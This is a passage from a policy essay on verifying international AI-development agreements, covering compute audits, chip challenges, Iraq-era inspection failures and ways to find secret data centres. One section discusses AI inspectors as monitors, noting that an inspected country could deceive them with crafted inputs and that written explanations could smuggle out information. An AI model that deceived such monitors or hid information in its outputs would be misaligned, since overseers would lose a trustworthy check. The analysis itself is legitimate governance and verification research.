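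The external devices could be used to audit the chips' work. The owner declares every job the chips performed, and a small, physically secured group of computers repeats parts of some jobs to check the declarations. The auditors then compare the declared total with the amount of computing estimated from the power readings. If the estimate is 95 units and the declared jobs add up to 80, the owner has to explain the other 15. In principle, the code and data never have to leave the secured computers.

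Another check would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip could answer in time, while a late reply might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield says the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing.

Both sides still have to trust the equipment. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so a check that relied on their built-in features would require China to trust an American company. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for such features. They suggest that both sides could vet the network taps instead, and could fit some versions to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the check on the link between the data centre and the outside world, and seeks a method that does not require a processor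 trusted by both sides.

These methods are not ready to replace inspectors. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate, allow two to five years for secure chip features. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. An agreement reached soon would therefore need more inspectors inside data centres, and its risks would be closest to those of the inspections in Iraq.

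*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI inspectors that would examine a project's code and commands on site and release only a verdict on whether it complied. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a year of daily verdicts could reveal at most 365 bits, far too few to smuggle out a model. This limit holds only if the inspector has no other way to communicate, since written explanations could conceal much more information.

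Countries might not trust an AI inspector built by a rival. An American AI inspector might overlook violations in the United States or falsely report one in China, and a false report could be used to justify sabotage. The country being inspected could also try to deceive the inspector. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still fairly easy to write inputs that made leading models behave in ways their developers had tried to prevent.

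Each government could supply its own AI inspector, and both inspectors could run in the same sealed computer. If both reported compliance, neither government would have to trust the other's model. But if the inspectors disagreed, a person would have to look at the evidence, which would put the owner's secrets at risk again. The two governments would need to agree in advance who would do this and what they could see.

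### Matching the failures in Iraq to design choices

The November 2025 draft leaves many details to later annexes, so its gaps are not necessarily deliberate. They still show what negotiators would have to add:

| Question | UNSCOM | A safer choice | The November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors? | Governments lent and paid most of them | The inspecting body | Both sides approve inspectors for challenge inspections; no general rule on who pays them |
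| Who builds and opens the equipment? | The United States built the camera relays, and UNSCOM never examined them | Both sides examine the design and take devices apart | The technical body chooses the methods; no rule on joint examination |
| Who can decode the data? | Foreign agencies, then only the NSA | Both governments together, or neither | No rule |
| Who receives the results? | UNSCOM and governments that debriefed inspectors | Everyone gets a verdict; details follow only in a dispute | The United States and China get everything |
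| Can a report trigger an attack? | Butler's report preceded the bombing by a day | A separate body considers the finding before anyone uses force | Members may attack on their own judgement, with review afterwards |
| Does a withdrawal of staff signal an attack? | Yes, in December 1998 | Routine rotations and a way to explain sudden departures | No rule |

Employing inspectors directly, as UNMOVIC did, would not control where they work afterwards. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so an inspecting body would probably hire people from those companies, and many would probably return to them. An inspector could benefit a future employer just by remembering how a rival had solved a problem. The body could require a waiting period before inspectors joined a competitor, but it would have to pay them enough to accept one.

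Examining every piece of equipment for hidden parts would be harder than in Iraq, because a large data centre might contain thousands of monitoring devices. The two sides could choose some at random and take them apart. If a supplier had tampered with a share p of the devices, and engineers could recognise the tampering, the chance of finding at least one bad device among k of them would be about:

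**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Opening 30 of 1,000 devices at random would expose tampering about 96 per cent of the time if the supplier had altered 100 of them, but only 3 per cent of the time if it had altered one. Random checks would therefore deter widespread tampering but could easily miss a single listening device. Engineers would have to examine every one of the few devices that collect data from the whole building, and re-examine them after each repair.

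Some monitoring equipment would openly be used for enforcement as well. The draft allows for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. An attacker who gained control of that switch could sabotage the centre without entering it. Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under the draft, at least the United States and China would have to approve, which would protect them from each other better than it would protect a third country from both.

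Engineers could encrypt the records so that opening them required a key from each government, as opening the equipment store did under the INF Treaty. A country that had broken the agreement would refuse to use its key. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would discourage stalling, but a country might have another reason to refuse, as Iraq sometimes did. The records might contain military work unrelated to the limit, for example. The country should be able to offer another way to prove its innocence before its refusal counts as a violation.

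A delay between a finding and any use of force would give others time to check the evidence. The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days the centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 43 times the permitted number of operations. Negotiators could partly solve this by having the owner shut down the suspected chips while inspectors investigate. The draft already requires chips to be off when nobody can verify what they are doing. A shutdown would be costly for an innocent owner, but much easier to reverse than a bombing.

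The risk from inspectors' departures is harder to remove. If the American inspectors at a Chinese data centre left suddenly, China might conclude that an attack was coming and strike first or move its most valuable equipment. Regular rotations would make ordinary departures less alarming, and the US could explain an unusual one through the new US–China channel for AI incidents. But a government planning to bomb the building would still want its people out, and no rule should make them stay. Remote monitoring would largely remove this signal, because fewer inspectors would live near the site, but it would also remove whatever protection their presence gave the host against a surprise strike.

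### Finding secret data centres

An inspection body that limited its contact with intelligence agencies might be unable to find undeclared sites. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence. In the fourth, Iraq, UNSCOM also depended on such tips. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six methods of verifying AI agreements, though they consider its effectiveness unclear and its findings hard for others to check.

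Secret data centres could become harder to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide AI chips under the sea and whether observers could detect them by heat, sound or sight. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether such centres could be large enough to train leading models. Better training methods may make detection harder than undersea sites would, because they reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues say that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years and 1,200 in four. They expect intelligence agencies to find centres with 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether agencies would find those with 1,000. Partly for this reason, they want to ban much of the research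 that makes training more efficient.

The objection is strong against a body that refuses all intelligence, but weaker against one that accepts tips and sends nothing back. Governments might share less with such a body, though it is unclear from UNMOVIC's experience how much less. Still, the United States and China would each have a strong interest in exposing the other's secret data centres, and might provide tips for that reason alone, even if they could not see inside every declared one.

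### The argument for mutual exposure

Supporters of deterrence can object that these precautions protect data centres that ought to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared buildings partly because this makes them easier to disable. On this view, a country that hides its data centres from saboteurs will be more tempted to make a dash for dominance, much as a missile shield might encourage a nuclear power to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar argument in 1972, when they limited their defences against each other's missiles.

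The argument is most convincing if both sides are equally exposed and use sabotage only to stop a dangerous project. But a government that is behind in the AI race would also have a reason to sabotage a rival that was obeying every rule. Detailed knowledge of the rival's buildings would make the sabotage easier, and the victim might not be able to prove who did it. If one country could disable the other's centres while keeping its own running, each would have a reason to attack first in a crisis.

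As in Iraq, a government that saw its declared sites as targets would also have a reason to keep its most important work elsewhere. Deterrence requires a rival to know that a dangerous project exists and roughly how large it is. A count of chips and a reliable finding on how they are used could give both sides this information. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for enough detail to keep an attack away from ordinary AI services. A government could give its rivals a list of the buildings that provide those services without showing them the inside of its other buildings.
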